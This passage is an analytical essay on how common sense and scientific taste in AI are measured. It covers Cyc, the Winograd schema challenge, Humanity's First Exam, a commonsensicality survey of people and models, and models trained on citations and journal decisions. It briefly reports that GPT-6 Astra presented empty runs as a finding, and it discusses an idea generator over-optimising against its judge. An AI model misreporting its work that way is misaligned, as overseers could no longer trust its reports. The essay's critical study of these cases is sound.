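Cyc did find commercial uses. The Cleveland Clinic, for example, used it to let researchers query decades of heart-surgery records in ordinary language. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with banks to detect insider trading. Cyc found one potential case using an organisational chart, which showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other.

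An investigator looking only at the trades would have missed that link, but could check every step of Cyc's reasoning. This is a strength of written rules. But Cyc did not learn a client's business by itself, so for each new job the staff had to interview experts and feed in the client's documents.

Lenat compared Cyc to a pump that needs priming. He promised that once people had put in enough knowledge by hand, it would read texts, learn from them and run its own scientific experiments. Liu calls the project a failure because this never happened, despite repeated predictions that it soon would. Liu also says that Cycorp was secretive and insular, and that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc.

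Lenat's defenders mostly judge Cyc by whether it was worth trying. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, credits Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make AI work with explicit symbols, after others had mainly theorised about it. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it himself and thinks it showed the need to go beyond logic. They disagree with Cyc's critics less than the word "failure" suggests, because an experiment can be worth doing and still have a negative result. Lenat's forecast about the pump was clear, and after almost 40 years it had not come true.

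It is harder to say why. Cyc may have lacked crucial knowledge, or failed to find the right knowledge when it needed it. Bar-Hillel had raised the second possibility in 1958, and the problem gets worse as the knowledge base grows. Thirty million assertions form about 450 trillion pairs, and a computer examining a million pairs a second would need 14 years to check them all. Cyc's engineers wrote dozens of specialised modules that handled common kinds of reasoning without such a search. Because of the secrecy, outsiders can't easily tell how well these modules worked, or whether the better explanation is that hand-written logic was the wrong form for the knowledge.

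### The trophy and the suitcase

A tester can write a question that people answer by common sense and see whether the machine gets it right, without settling what form the knowledge should take. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed questions built on sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." What is too large? The answer is obviously the trophy. If the last word is changed to "small", the suitcase is what is too small.

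Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a similar one. In Winograd's version, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit either because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the challenge with Levesque, later co-wrote its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

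The pairing was the main protection against cheating. Testers picked one sentence of each pair at random. A program that always chose the noun nearest to the pronoun would give the same answer to both sentences, so it would be right half the time, no better than guessing. The same is true of any program that ignored the word that differs between the two sentences.

Other rules excluded sentences whose wording gave away the answer. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or carcinogenic in the alternate version, failed because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast failed because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Sentences also had to be so natural that a reader would hardly notice the ambiguity.

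Few sentences satisfy all of this. Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month, and produced about three schemas an hour. He had to give up on "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]", because "foolish mistake" is a much more familiar phrase than "foolish book". The standard collection stopped at 285 sentences. Some depend on the reader's society, such as one in which Charlie is ungrateful to Bob for paying for college, which might not work where college is nearly free. (Researchers dispute the answer labels in other common-sense benchmarks too.)

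In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines, warned Davis by email that engineers would find brute-force techniques for the challenge "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could solve the challenge. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance.

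### How language models won

These scores are old now, but they changed strikingly fast. All except the competition result are for the same 273 sentences.

| Date | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entrants in the only competition, on 60 related pronoun problems | 58% |
| 2018 | A rule-based system that searched for relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | An early language model | 63.7% |
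| May 2019 | Kocijan's system, a language model with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | A stronger model with extra training on thousands of similar puzzles | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

People get between 90% and 96% of such problems right in most studies. Several of the losing entrants in 2016 had used something like Lenat's method on a small scale. They wrote down the knowledge needed for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new ones.

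A language model doesn't need such a list. It learns to predict words from a large body of text, so it can estimate how probable any sentence is. A tester replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and takes the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. Nobody tells the model how containers work, so its estimates depend on whatever it has absorbed from millions of sentences about things that do and don't fit. Extra training on similar puzzles raised the scores further, but GPT-3 came close to the record without it because it was a much larger model trained on more text.

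The models may have answered some questions by word association alone. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences broke the rule against it. In one, a tree crashes through the roof in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People speak of repairing roofs far more often than of repairing trees.

Those 37 sentences can explain only a small part of the result, because a program that got all of them right and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. The system that scored 90.1% must have answered at least 88% of the other 236 correctly. Kocijan and colleagues cite work by Yanai Elazar and others, who blamed subtler problems, including lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and knowledge that leaked in from the training text. Scores dropped significantly when Elazar's group corrected for these. Even without leaks, scoring each sentence separately is generous,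 because a model that gets 90% of the sentences right may get both sentences right in only 80% of the pairs.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but was not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need everyday knowledge to work out what the pronouns referred to, because people seem to use it, but they now thought a model could do it from patterns in language. The sentences also left out large areas of everyday life, including nearly all reasoning about what other people know and the way yarn behaves in knitting.

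The designers had considered asking for explanations but decided against it because they had no clear way to grade them. When others later collected correct and incorrect explanations for the same sentences, models that had picked the right noun often couldn't pick the right explanation.

The argument about patterns is weaker than it looks. Machines may be able to solve a problem by a different method from ours, so using a different method doesn't show that they lack the ability. Kocijan and colleagues have a better argument, which is about transfer. Someone who understands the facts about size and fit that settle the trophy sentence can also use them to load a van, follow a film in which someone packs a box, or cut an article to a word limit. In 2022 there was little evidence that language models could do this reliably, and a score on pronoun questions could not provide it.

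Models have improved greatly since then, so we can learn little about current ones from the finding about explanations. Kocijan and colleagues' recommendation has held up better. They wanted larger tasks, such as new jobs that a system carries out from verbal instructions, even though these are harder to mark. Epoch AI's trials on its own work were tasks of this kind, and GPT-6 Astra showed a lapse of common sense in them when it presented its empty runs as a finding.

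### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google returned to short questions with clear answers, but changed what counts as a pass. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

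The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right on every try across a whole family, the average for those five fell to about 86%. Some smaller, faster models did far worse, and one was consistently right on under 19% of the families. But even those models could nearly always get the right answer at least once in several attempts, so most of the failures look like lapses rather than missing abilities.

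Part of the fall is arithmetic. A model that gets each answer right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time, so the lower score is not necessarily evidence of a new weakness. The stricter score is still more useful to someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, because that person will have to deal with every mistake the model makes.

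The result is not a measure of common sense, however. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. A model that miscounts steaming mugs may have the knowledge that hot coffee steams but fail to detect the steam. Only 16 of the exam's 544 questions, about 3%, are classed as common-sense and physical reasoning.

The way the researchers chose the questions affects the figures too. They began with social media posts showing a leading model making a silly mistake, sorted the mistakes into types and wrote new questions of each type. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries, in May or June 2026. Each question also had to be simple and easy to relate to, and a wrong answer had to be shocking. So the 73% describes errors on questions chosen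 because at least one earlier model had got them wrong, and the share in everyday use could be quite different.

A few months earlier, models had scored far lower on another set of visual puzzles that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 puzzles, such as counting the loops in a tangle. The best, GPT-5.5, solved nine (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models may well do better. But either score alone, 97% or 11% on "easy" questions, would give a badly distorted idea of what models can see.

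### What a pass is evidence of

If a model answers 300 questions without a mistake, and they are a random draw from some larger set, we can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 1% of that set. Nobody can draw at random from everything that people take for granted, because no list of it exists. Cyc was an attempt to make one. Test designers instead write questions about whatever comes to mind, which is the part of common sense that somebody has already noticed.

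Tests of people have the same limitation and still work fairly well. A driving examiner watches a candidate on a few roads and licenses them for all the others. That is reasonable because people who can handle one set of roads can usually handle the rest. Levesque and his colleagues relied on a similar connection. In our experience, any person who understands the trophy sentence can also pack a suitcase. Nobody had comparable experience with machines, and the connection turned out to be much weaker in the models of 2019.

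So passing a test is good evidence that a machine will answer similar questions correctly, and weaker evidence that it will do well at anything else. This evidence is stronger if the questions are varied, if the developers could not have trained the machine for them, and if earlier machines that passed also proved reliable at other everyday tasks. Checking the last condition requires records of how those machines performed, and those records can improve as people use the systems and report what goes wrong.

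Google is also asking the public to find tasks that the leading models still fail, in a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Thousands of users will think of situations that a small team would not. But people share the mistakes that surprise or amuse them, and Kelly and colleagues accepted only entries that were shocking. A model that counts six fingers on a hand will attract attention, while a summary of a long meeting that leaves out the one objection everybody in the room took seriously may look fine to everyone who wasn't there.

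## What 2,046 people called common sense

Levesque could write an answer key for the question about the trophy and the suitcase because nobody seriously disputes which of them is too large. Much of what people call common sense is harder to mark. If a test asks whether accountants are good at mathematics, or whether a new employee will arrive early on the first day, the answer key may be just the opinion of whoever wrote the question.

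People usually define common sense as what all sensible people know. In *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, the Computational Social Science Lab (CSSLab) at the University of Pennsylvania calls this circular, because we can recognise sensible people only by their common sense. Listing examples doesn't work much better. In *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, Ruomeng Liu (2024) quotes a list by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher James Beattie that includes "I exist" but also the belief that ingratitude ought to be punished, a moral claim that is much easier to doubt.

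Two members of the lab, Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, measured common sense without deciding in advance who is sensible. For *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), they showed people thousands of claims and counted how many agreed with each.

### Two questions about each claim

Whiting and Watts collected 4,407 claims from seven sources. Somebody had thought each claim self-evident, or at least plausible enough to persuade other people.

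| Source | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People asked for a claim on a given subject | 832 | 5 is a lot bigger than 1. |
| Aphorisms from books | 709 | A doctor and a farmer know more than a doctor alone. |
| ATOMIC, a collection made for AI research | 697 | If max accepts the job then max intends to to be employed. |
| Political campaign emails | 668 | Abolish the police is an extreme stance taken by democrats. |
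| People asked to complete a sentence | 630 | If alex sees a bat he will poke the bat. |
| ConceptNet, another AI collection | 581 | A ball is round. |
| News media | 290 | A low covid positivity rate should allow for restrictions to be loosened. |

In September 2022 the researchers recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept 2,046 of them. Each rater saw 50 claims chosen at random, and about 23 people rated each claim. Raters said whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

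The first question gives a claim's *consensus*, which measures how far the raters are from an even split. The second gives its *awareness*, the share of raters who correctly predicted which side the majority took. *Commonsensicality* combines the two. If $p$ is the share of raters who agree with the claim, then

$$\text{consensus} = 2\,|p - 0.5|, \qquad \text{commonsensicality} = \sqrt{\text{consensus} \times \text{awareness}}$$

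Whiting and Watts used the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers' product, because a claim should score well only if people agree about it and also know that they agree. If either number is zero, the score is zero.

Twelve of 21 raters agreed with the claim "Eighty percent of success is showing up", so $p$ is about 0.57 and consensus is about 0.14. Even if all 21 had predicted the majority correctly, commonsensicality would be only √(0.14 × 1), or about 0.38. If 14 had predicted it correctly, commonsensicality would be about 0.31. The raters were about as divided as 21 people answering by coin toss, whose consensus would average about 0.18.

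"Experience is imperative to run a country" scored much higher. Nineteen of 22 raters agreed with it and 21 predicted that most people would, which gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a commonsensicality of 0.83. The median commonsensicality for all the claims was 0.70. A claim gets that score if, for example, 77% of people agree with it and 91% predict that most will.

Raters also get scores. A rater's consensus is the share of the 50 claims they rated on which they sided with the majority, and their awareness is the share on which they correctly predicted the majority view. Someone who sided with the majority on 40 claims and predicted it on 45 would score √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%. The median rater scored 79%.

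### What people agreed about

Plain statements of fact about the physical world scored highest. On a scale of 0 to 100, facts scored about 9 points higher than opinions on average. A "fact" here is any claim that someone could check, true or false. A claim that everybody rejects scores as high as one that everybody accepts. Literal statements scored higher than figures of speech, and descriptions of everyday experience higher than abstract rules.

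Claims about technology, natural science and geography scored high, while claims about philosophy, social science and religion scored low. People also overestimated how many others would agree with them on religious claims, but their estimates for technical claims were almost exactly right.

Claims that people gave when asked directly also scored higher than claims from the news, campaign emails and aphorisms. In Ruomeng Liu's summary, what people offer as common sense when asked differs systematically from what they call common sense during an argument. That seems natural, since campaigns have little reason to tell voters obvious facts, such as that a ball is round.

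Age, gender, education, income and politics barely predicted a rater's score. Two psychological tests predicted it better. In one, people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of their eyes, and in the other, they solve problems whose tempting first answer is wrong. The link with the eye test is unsurprising, since the score partly depends on predicting other people.

The result for politics doesn't show that Democrats and Republicans share the same common sense. Two people who each side with the majority on 40 of the same 50 claims both have a consensus of 80%, but they could disagree with each other on as many as 20 of the claims. Partisan claims were also a minority of the collection, so even a consistent difference over them would have had a limited effect on anyone's total.

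### How quickly agreement runs out

To find out how much people hold in common, Whiting and Watts needed to compare people's beliefs directly. They looked for groups whose members all gave the same pair of answers to each claim in some set. They called this *pq* common sense, where $p$ is the share of people in the group and $q$ is the share of claims they all answered alike.

Their survey couldn't supply this directly, because covering every combination of rater and claim would have taken about 9 million ratings and they had 102,300, or roughly 1%. As CSSLab explains, they trained a model to predict the missing answers from the answers people gave and information about the raters and claims. They then searched for the groups using a sample of 50 claims, chosen to range from the most agreed-upon to the least.

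Larger groups shared fewer claims. About 8% of people gave the same answers to a quarter of the claims, and almost no one shared half of them. Ruomeng Liu says these figures are probably too high, partly because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

People can agree about most claims taken one at a time and still produce a figure as low as 8%, if they each depart from the majority on different claims. A quarter of 50 claims is 12 or 13, and agreement on that many at once is a demanding standard. Suppose that 82% of people give the most popular pair of answers to each claim, independently of their other answers. Then about 8% would give it on all 12 or 13 claims, and less than 1% would on 25. Real answers aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

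The same arithmetic weakens the study's most quotable conclusion, which Gulf Today's *I took personality test — and realised something shocking* (2024) repeats, that perhaps no one's common sense, taken as a whole, is entirely shared by anyone else. This is very likely true, but it would also be true of people who agreed about nearly everything. If two people had an independent 99% chance of agreeing on each of the 4,407 claims, the chance that they agreed on all of them would be less than one in a billion billion.

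The survey gives stronger grounds for doubting particular beliefs. Someone who calls a claim common sense is predicting that other people will accept it, and for many of these claims that prediction is wrong. The wrong predictions are concentrated in politics, religion and advice about how to live, where people are especially likely to appeal to common sense because they lack decisive evidence.

### Answer keys that people reject

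If people disagree this much, common-sense tests for AI probably include some official answers that most people would consider wrong. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked ten such tests in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*. They took 30 questions from each test and had 24 people answer them, for a total of 240 people. On average, 63.5% of people agreed with the official answer. On 80 of the 300 questions, or 27%, fewer than half did.

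One question was whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. The official answer is no, but most people thought it was, and it is hard to say they were wrong without knowing what the speaker was replying to.

People answered by moving a slider from 1 to 100, and 58% of their ratings fell between 20 and 80. Many of them apparently thought the remark, joke, or moral choice they were rating was somewhat one thing and somewhat the other. An answer key that allows only "supportive" or "unsupportive" cannot record that opinion, even when everybody shares it.

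The 27% doesn't apply to common-sense tests in general. The ten tests included irony, dark humour and moral permissibility, where we would expect people to differ, but we wouldn't expect a quarter of the answers about trophies and suitcases to be wrong. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) asked people to rate how well each possible answer fitted a question on a subject such as time, and their ratings correlated at above 0.9. Correlations that high are easier to get when some of the options are plainly bad, but they do show that how much people disagree depends heavily on the questions.

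Common-sense tests are also difficult to check for faults. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) examined HellaSwag, a widely used test in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a short passage. Two sets of human annotators and a language model looked for faults in 100 of its questions. For some kinds of fault, the two sets of annotators agreed with each other less than the model agreed with one of them. An audit can therefore show that a test has bad questions without showing exactly which ones they are.

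### Language models as survey respondents

A researcher can also test a machine by giving it the survey that Whiting and Watts gave people, rather than marking it against an answer key. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) did this with 35 models in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They asked the two questions about each claim in separate chats, so that a model's opinion would not influence its prediction of other people's. They then compared each model with each person on the 50 claims that person had rated.

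Twenty-five of the 35 models fell below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people. These are some of the scores, in percent, with each model's mark on OpenBookQA, an ordinary multiple-choice test of everyday science:

| Model | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 88.2 |
| GPT-4 (April 2024 version) | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
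| Mistral-7B | 80.2 | 80.7 | 80.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 | not given |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 48.5 | 44.5 | 46.5 | 63.4 |

Mistral-7B, a small model that gets more than a fifth of the science questions wrong, scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude 3 Opus. Within a family of models, larger ones tended to score higher, by about 9 points for a tenfold increase in size. But across the collection, Nguyen and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's commonsensicality and how often users preferred its answers to another model's.

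Mistral-7B and GPT-5 predicted the majority's view about equally well. GPT-5 scored lower mainly because its own answers disagreed with that view more often, which doesn't show that it has less common sense. A respondent can disagree with the majority out of ignorance, or because the claim is an aphorism that doesn't hold up under much thought. Claude 3 Opus rejected "Eighty percent of success is showing up" and correctly predicted that most people would accept it. It lost a mark for consensus, though 9 of the 21 human raters had also rejected the claim.

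A model may also score higher if it tends to say yes. People put these claims forward because they believed them or wanted others to, so majorities presumably accepted most of them, and a model that answered "yes" every time might do quite well. It would be useful to report that score beside the others.

The gaps are also fairly small. GPT-5 is less than 4 points below the median person, and a person's score could easily move by 5 or 6 points with a different draw of 50 claims. People also had a slight advantage because their own votes helped decide the majority. When the researchers counted each model's vote too, most scores rose by 1 to 2 points and the ranking changed little.

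A second experiment treated each model as a population. If a model answered "yes" with a probability of 70%, the researchers assumed that 70% of an imaginary public agreed. They then calculated each claim's commonsensicality in this public and compared it with the human score. The highest correlation for any model was 0.43. As a baseline, the researchers randomly split the human raters into two halves and found a correlation of 0.60 between the halves' scores for the same claims.

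That baseline is rather low, largely because each half had only about a dozen raters per claim. It also makes the models look closer to people than they were, because the researchers compared the models with the full set of raters, whose averages are steadier than those of either half. If the differences between the halves behave like random noise, a perfect predictor of public opinion would reach about 0.87, roughly twice the best model's figure.

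Many models did badly here because they were overconfident. They answered almost every question with a probability near 0 or 100%, so their imaginary publics were nearly unanimous about claims that divide real people. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training cause this by rewarding a model for settling on one good answer. The correlation was only 0.13 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, compared with 0.33 for the older GPT-3.5.

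Nearly all of these models date from mid-2024 or earlier, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has had several successors. More capable models may do better, but the scores are not a strong reason to expect it, because GPT-5 did worse than the GPT-4 version released 16 months earlier.

The 2026 test *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* borrows the method by asking annotators whether they accept an answer themselves and whether most adults would. Its guidelines swap the names Whiting and Watts gave these questions, "awareness" and "consensus". More seriously, only two people judge each item. Two people can catch an absurd answer, but their judgments can't show whether 55% or 95% of adults would accept a reasonable one.

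### Whose agreement, and agreement with what

All but ten of the raters were American, and all took the survey in English. About 80% were white, and 62% had at least a four-year college degree, compared with well under half of American adults. Twice as many were Democrats as Republicans. In the survey's results, "most people" agreeing with a claim from a campaign email means most people in this group, and a group with different politics might have had a different majority on partisan questions.

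A wider sample would probably reveal more disagreement. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* found that societies differ in which everyday behaviours they consider appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for national wealth and how close the societies' languages are. A student project at Penn has worked on translating the survey into several languages (Penn CURF, *Quantifying Common Sense*, 2024). According to CSSLab, the public version drew more than 100,000 visitors in one week after newspapers wrote about it. This offers a larger sample, but people who choose to test their common sense online are hardly representative.

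A more serious objection concerns the choice of claims. Of these, 16% are aphorisms and another 15% come from campaign emails. Few people would call "Without craftsmanship inspiration is a mere reed shaken in the wind" common sense, even if they agreed with it. Some of the ATOMIC claims are barely grammatical, so raters may have been objecting to the wording rather than the belief. Whiting and Watts can reply that people do present such claims as obvious, and that they wanted to know how often others agree. That is a fair defense of a finding about what people *call* common sense, but a less convincing defense of the finding that common sense itself is rare.

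The score may also reward conformity. The raters couldn't see one another's answers, so they weren't giving in to pressure as they answered, but people from the same society learn many of the same opinions, good and bad. The score does leave some room for dissent. A rater who predicted the majority perfectly but agreed with it only 63% of the time would still match the median person's score. But disagreeing lowers a rater's score by the same amount whether the rater is confused or the majority is wrong, as it is about shared birthdays.

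We also can't rely on the raters to notice when the majority is wrong. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* reports that when people choose between two answers in experiments, their confidence depends on how many others choose the same answer rather than on whether it is correct. The usual explanation is that people with similar backgrounds rely on the same cues, which can mislead all of them. If this also holds for common sense, the feeling that something is obvious is fair evidence that other people will find it obvious, but much weaker evidence that it is true.

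### Too obvious to ask

Defenders of common sense can object that the survey used the wrong kind of statements. Lenat built Cyc around beliefs that nobody bothers to state. Another of his examples, quoted in *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition*, is that an object can't be in two places at once. Nobody writes that in a campaign email or publishes it as an aphorism. A collection of statements people thought worth making will contain few of the beliefs that everyone already holds, and those may be most of common sense.

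Even the disagreements in the survey depend on such beliefs. The 12 people who agreed with the statement about showing up and the 9 who didn't all assumed that people want success, that a person who stays at home hasn't shown up, and that words don't change their meaning partway through a sentence. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that all disagreement depends on shared beliefs, because two people who don't have a great many in common can't tell what they are disagreeing about.

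The defence seriously weakens the *pq* result. Whiting and Watts could have added 150 obvious truths to their sample of 50 claims. If everyone had accepted them and expected others to, the group of 8% who shared a quarter of the claims would have shared about 81%, and all 2,046 raters would have shared at least 75%, with no change in anyone's beliefs. How much common sense people share therefore depends on how many obvious claims the researcher includes, and there is no natural choice for that number.

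But a defense of common sense that relies on such beliefs doesn't cover most appeals to it. People usually appeal to common sense in an argument, and these beliefs are too dull to argue about. Everyone agrees that an object is in one place at a time, but that doesn't help a politician who calls a tax cut common sense. For claims like the politician's, the survey is a reasonable guide, and it suggests that the appeal often fails.

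A developer may care more about the dull beliefs, since a machine that lacks one could do something no person would think to forbid. A survey is a poor way to look for such gaps, because a household robot might answer correctly that keys can't be in two places at once, yet keep searching the hall for keys it has already found in the kitchen.

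## Learning scientific taste from citations and journal decisions

Whiting and Watts asked people what they think, but scientists also leave a record of their preferences in the course of their work. Each time they cite a paper, accept one for a journal or begin a project, they choose it over others. Databases hold millions of these choices, and developers have begun to train models on them.

People tried to predict citations long before language models. *MIRAI* (2026) describes early systems that used a paper's content, authors and journal, and a later one that sorted papers by impact with 80% accuracy from titles and abstracts alone. Similar papers are harder to rank. In December 2025, three researchers ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and reward, by how fast they gathered citations in their first 15 months. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini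 2.5 Pro all predicted the ranking poorly from a summary of each paper's core idea. But the papers covered similar topics and all had at least 20 citations, so there was little to distinguish them.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge on far more data. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They appeal to Hume, who thought that a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as the verdict of a research community. In their definition, the impact of a paper $p$ is the number of citations it can expect over all future years,

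$$I(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[c_t(p)]$$

where $c_t(p)$ is the number it receives in year $t$. A judge has good taste if it can usually tell which of two papers has the larger $I$. Nobody can count future citations, so the training data use the count so far.

A model trained on raw citation counts would mainly learn that old papers and papers in large fields are cited more. Tong and colleagues therefore took 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept only pairs whose citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30%. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

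The model reads both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which has more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. If all eight attempts get the same result, the model learns nothing from the pair.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of new papers with wider gaps, of at least 32 citations and 50%. An answer counted only if the model chose correctly with the papers in both orders. These are the results for the best judge, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters:

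| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
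| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

GPT-5.4, a much more general model, scored 81.6% on the main test without this training, so the judge's lead is small enough to be chance. Some small models improved far more, one of them from 5.3% to 61.9%. But 5.3% is well below the score expected from random guessing, which suggests that the model had been choosing by position. Part of its improvement probably came from no longer doing so.

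The judge's accuracy rose by about 12 points even on papers from 2025, which came out after the underlying model's release. This is good evidence that the judge isn't merely remembering famous work. However, Tong and colleagues took the citation counts in July 2026, when the papers were between about 7 and 19 months old, so the test measures how well the judge predicts early popularity and provides little evidence about long-term impact.

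The conference pairs were easy because they matched submissions from the top 10% of review scores with ones from the bottom 10%. The last row uses an attention score, which counts mentions in places such as news and social media. Tong and colleagues take the result as a sign that the learned judgement is general, though they grant that the score does not measure quality. A model that had learned what attracts attention would also pass this test.

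Other researchers have tried to improve on raw citation counts. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores papers in six disciplines on an index with seven bibliometric dimensions. Most of the ten models did better with bibliometric tools. If those tools supply the kind of data that goes into the index, we would expect this improvement whether or not the models have any taste.

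### Ideas written to please the judge

Tong and colleagues then used a judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes eight ideas for follow-up work. The judge compares each idea with the other seven, and the idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.

GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voting by majority, preferred the trained generator's idea to the untrained one's for 81.5% of test papers. But when Tong and colleagues trained another generator against a judge that had never seen the citation data, it beat the untrained one for 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on what the judge had learned from citations. The first generator also won 54.2% of its contests against the three voting models themselves.

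Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of these ideas. The voting models predicted which idea would get more citations, so their votes are forecasts too. The judge also learned from abstracts of finished papers, which usually report what happened, but the generator writes abstracts in the same style before any work has been done. It can describe excellent results, and the judge cannot check whether they would occur, so over-optimisation is an obvious risk.

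### Predicting the journal

Gong and colleagues think citations are the wrong record to learn from. Citations build up over years, depend partly on a journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and aren't available when reviewers decide whether an idea deserves attention. Gong and colleagues instead used that decision, as shown by which journal published the work.

Researchers worked with experts to sort journals in eight social sciences into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. They turned articles published after June 2025 into short pitches that kept the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. The model had to name the journal's tier from the pitch. It had trained on about 2,100 to 5,600 other pitches per field and learned to answer without giving reasons.

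The best model for each field got between 55.0% right, in public administration, and 85.5%, in psychology. In management, Gong and colleagues also tested 11 leading general models, 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 junior researchers:

| Judge of the management pitches | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
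| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
| Best leading model | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The experts' agreement on tiers was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.047. Their agreement was higher (0.307) on a measure that gives credit for near misses, so they shared a rough sense of which pitches were stronger.

The table probably makes the experts look worse than they are. Each pitch had only about three expert ratings, and the majority figure leaves out the 31 of 120 pitches with tied votes. Editors normally see the methods and results, which may be what gets a paper into a good journal. An expert who disagrees with the journal's decision isn't necessarily wrong about the idea.

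The table also understates how well the general models judge pitches. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When asked only which of two pitches belonged to the higher tier, GPT-5.2 got 78.7% right. Training on the journal record raised GPT-4.1 from 76.0% to 84.3% on this task. So the training did improve the ranking, but much of the large gap in the table comes from knowing where the field sets the boundaries between tiers.

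A model might also have learned that certain topics go with certain journals. Gong and colleagues reply that surface clues can't be enough, because models without the training stay near chance. This is a weak reply, since those models were never taught which clues go with which tier. A better test was to shorten the pitches to brief idea statements. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller version's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so the smaller one apparently relied heavily on details that the shorter text left out.

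Gong and colleagues also rewarded a model for reasoning its way to the right tier, but it reached only 40.3%. They take this as a sign that taste is tacit and that examples teach it better than explanations. They may be right, but they tried only one such method in one field, and Tong and colleagues' judge, which reasons before it answers, does well.

### What researchers did next

A researcher's taste shows in what she chooses to work on as well as in what she praises. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) compared the choices of AI agents with those of four research communities: machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research. The agents searched each field's literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in all. The researchers then compared these proposals with papers that the same communities published between January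 and August 2026.

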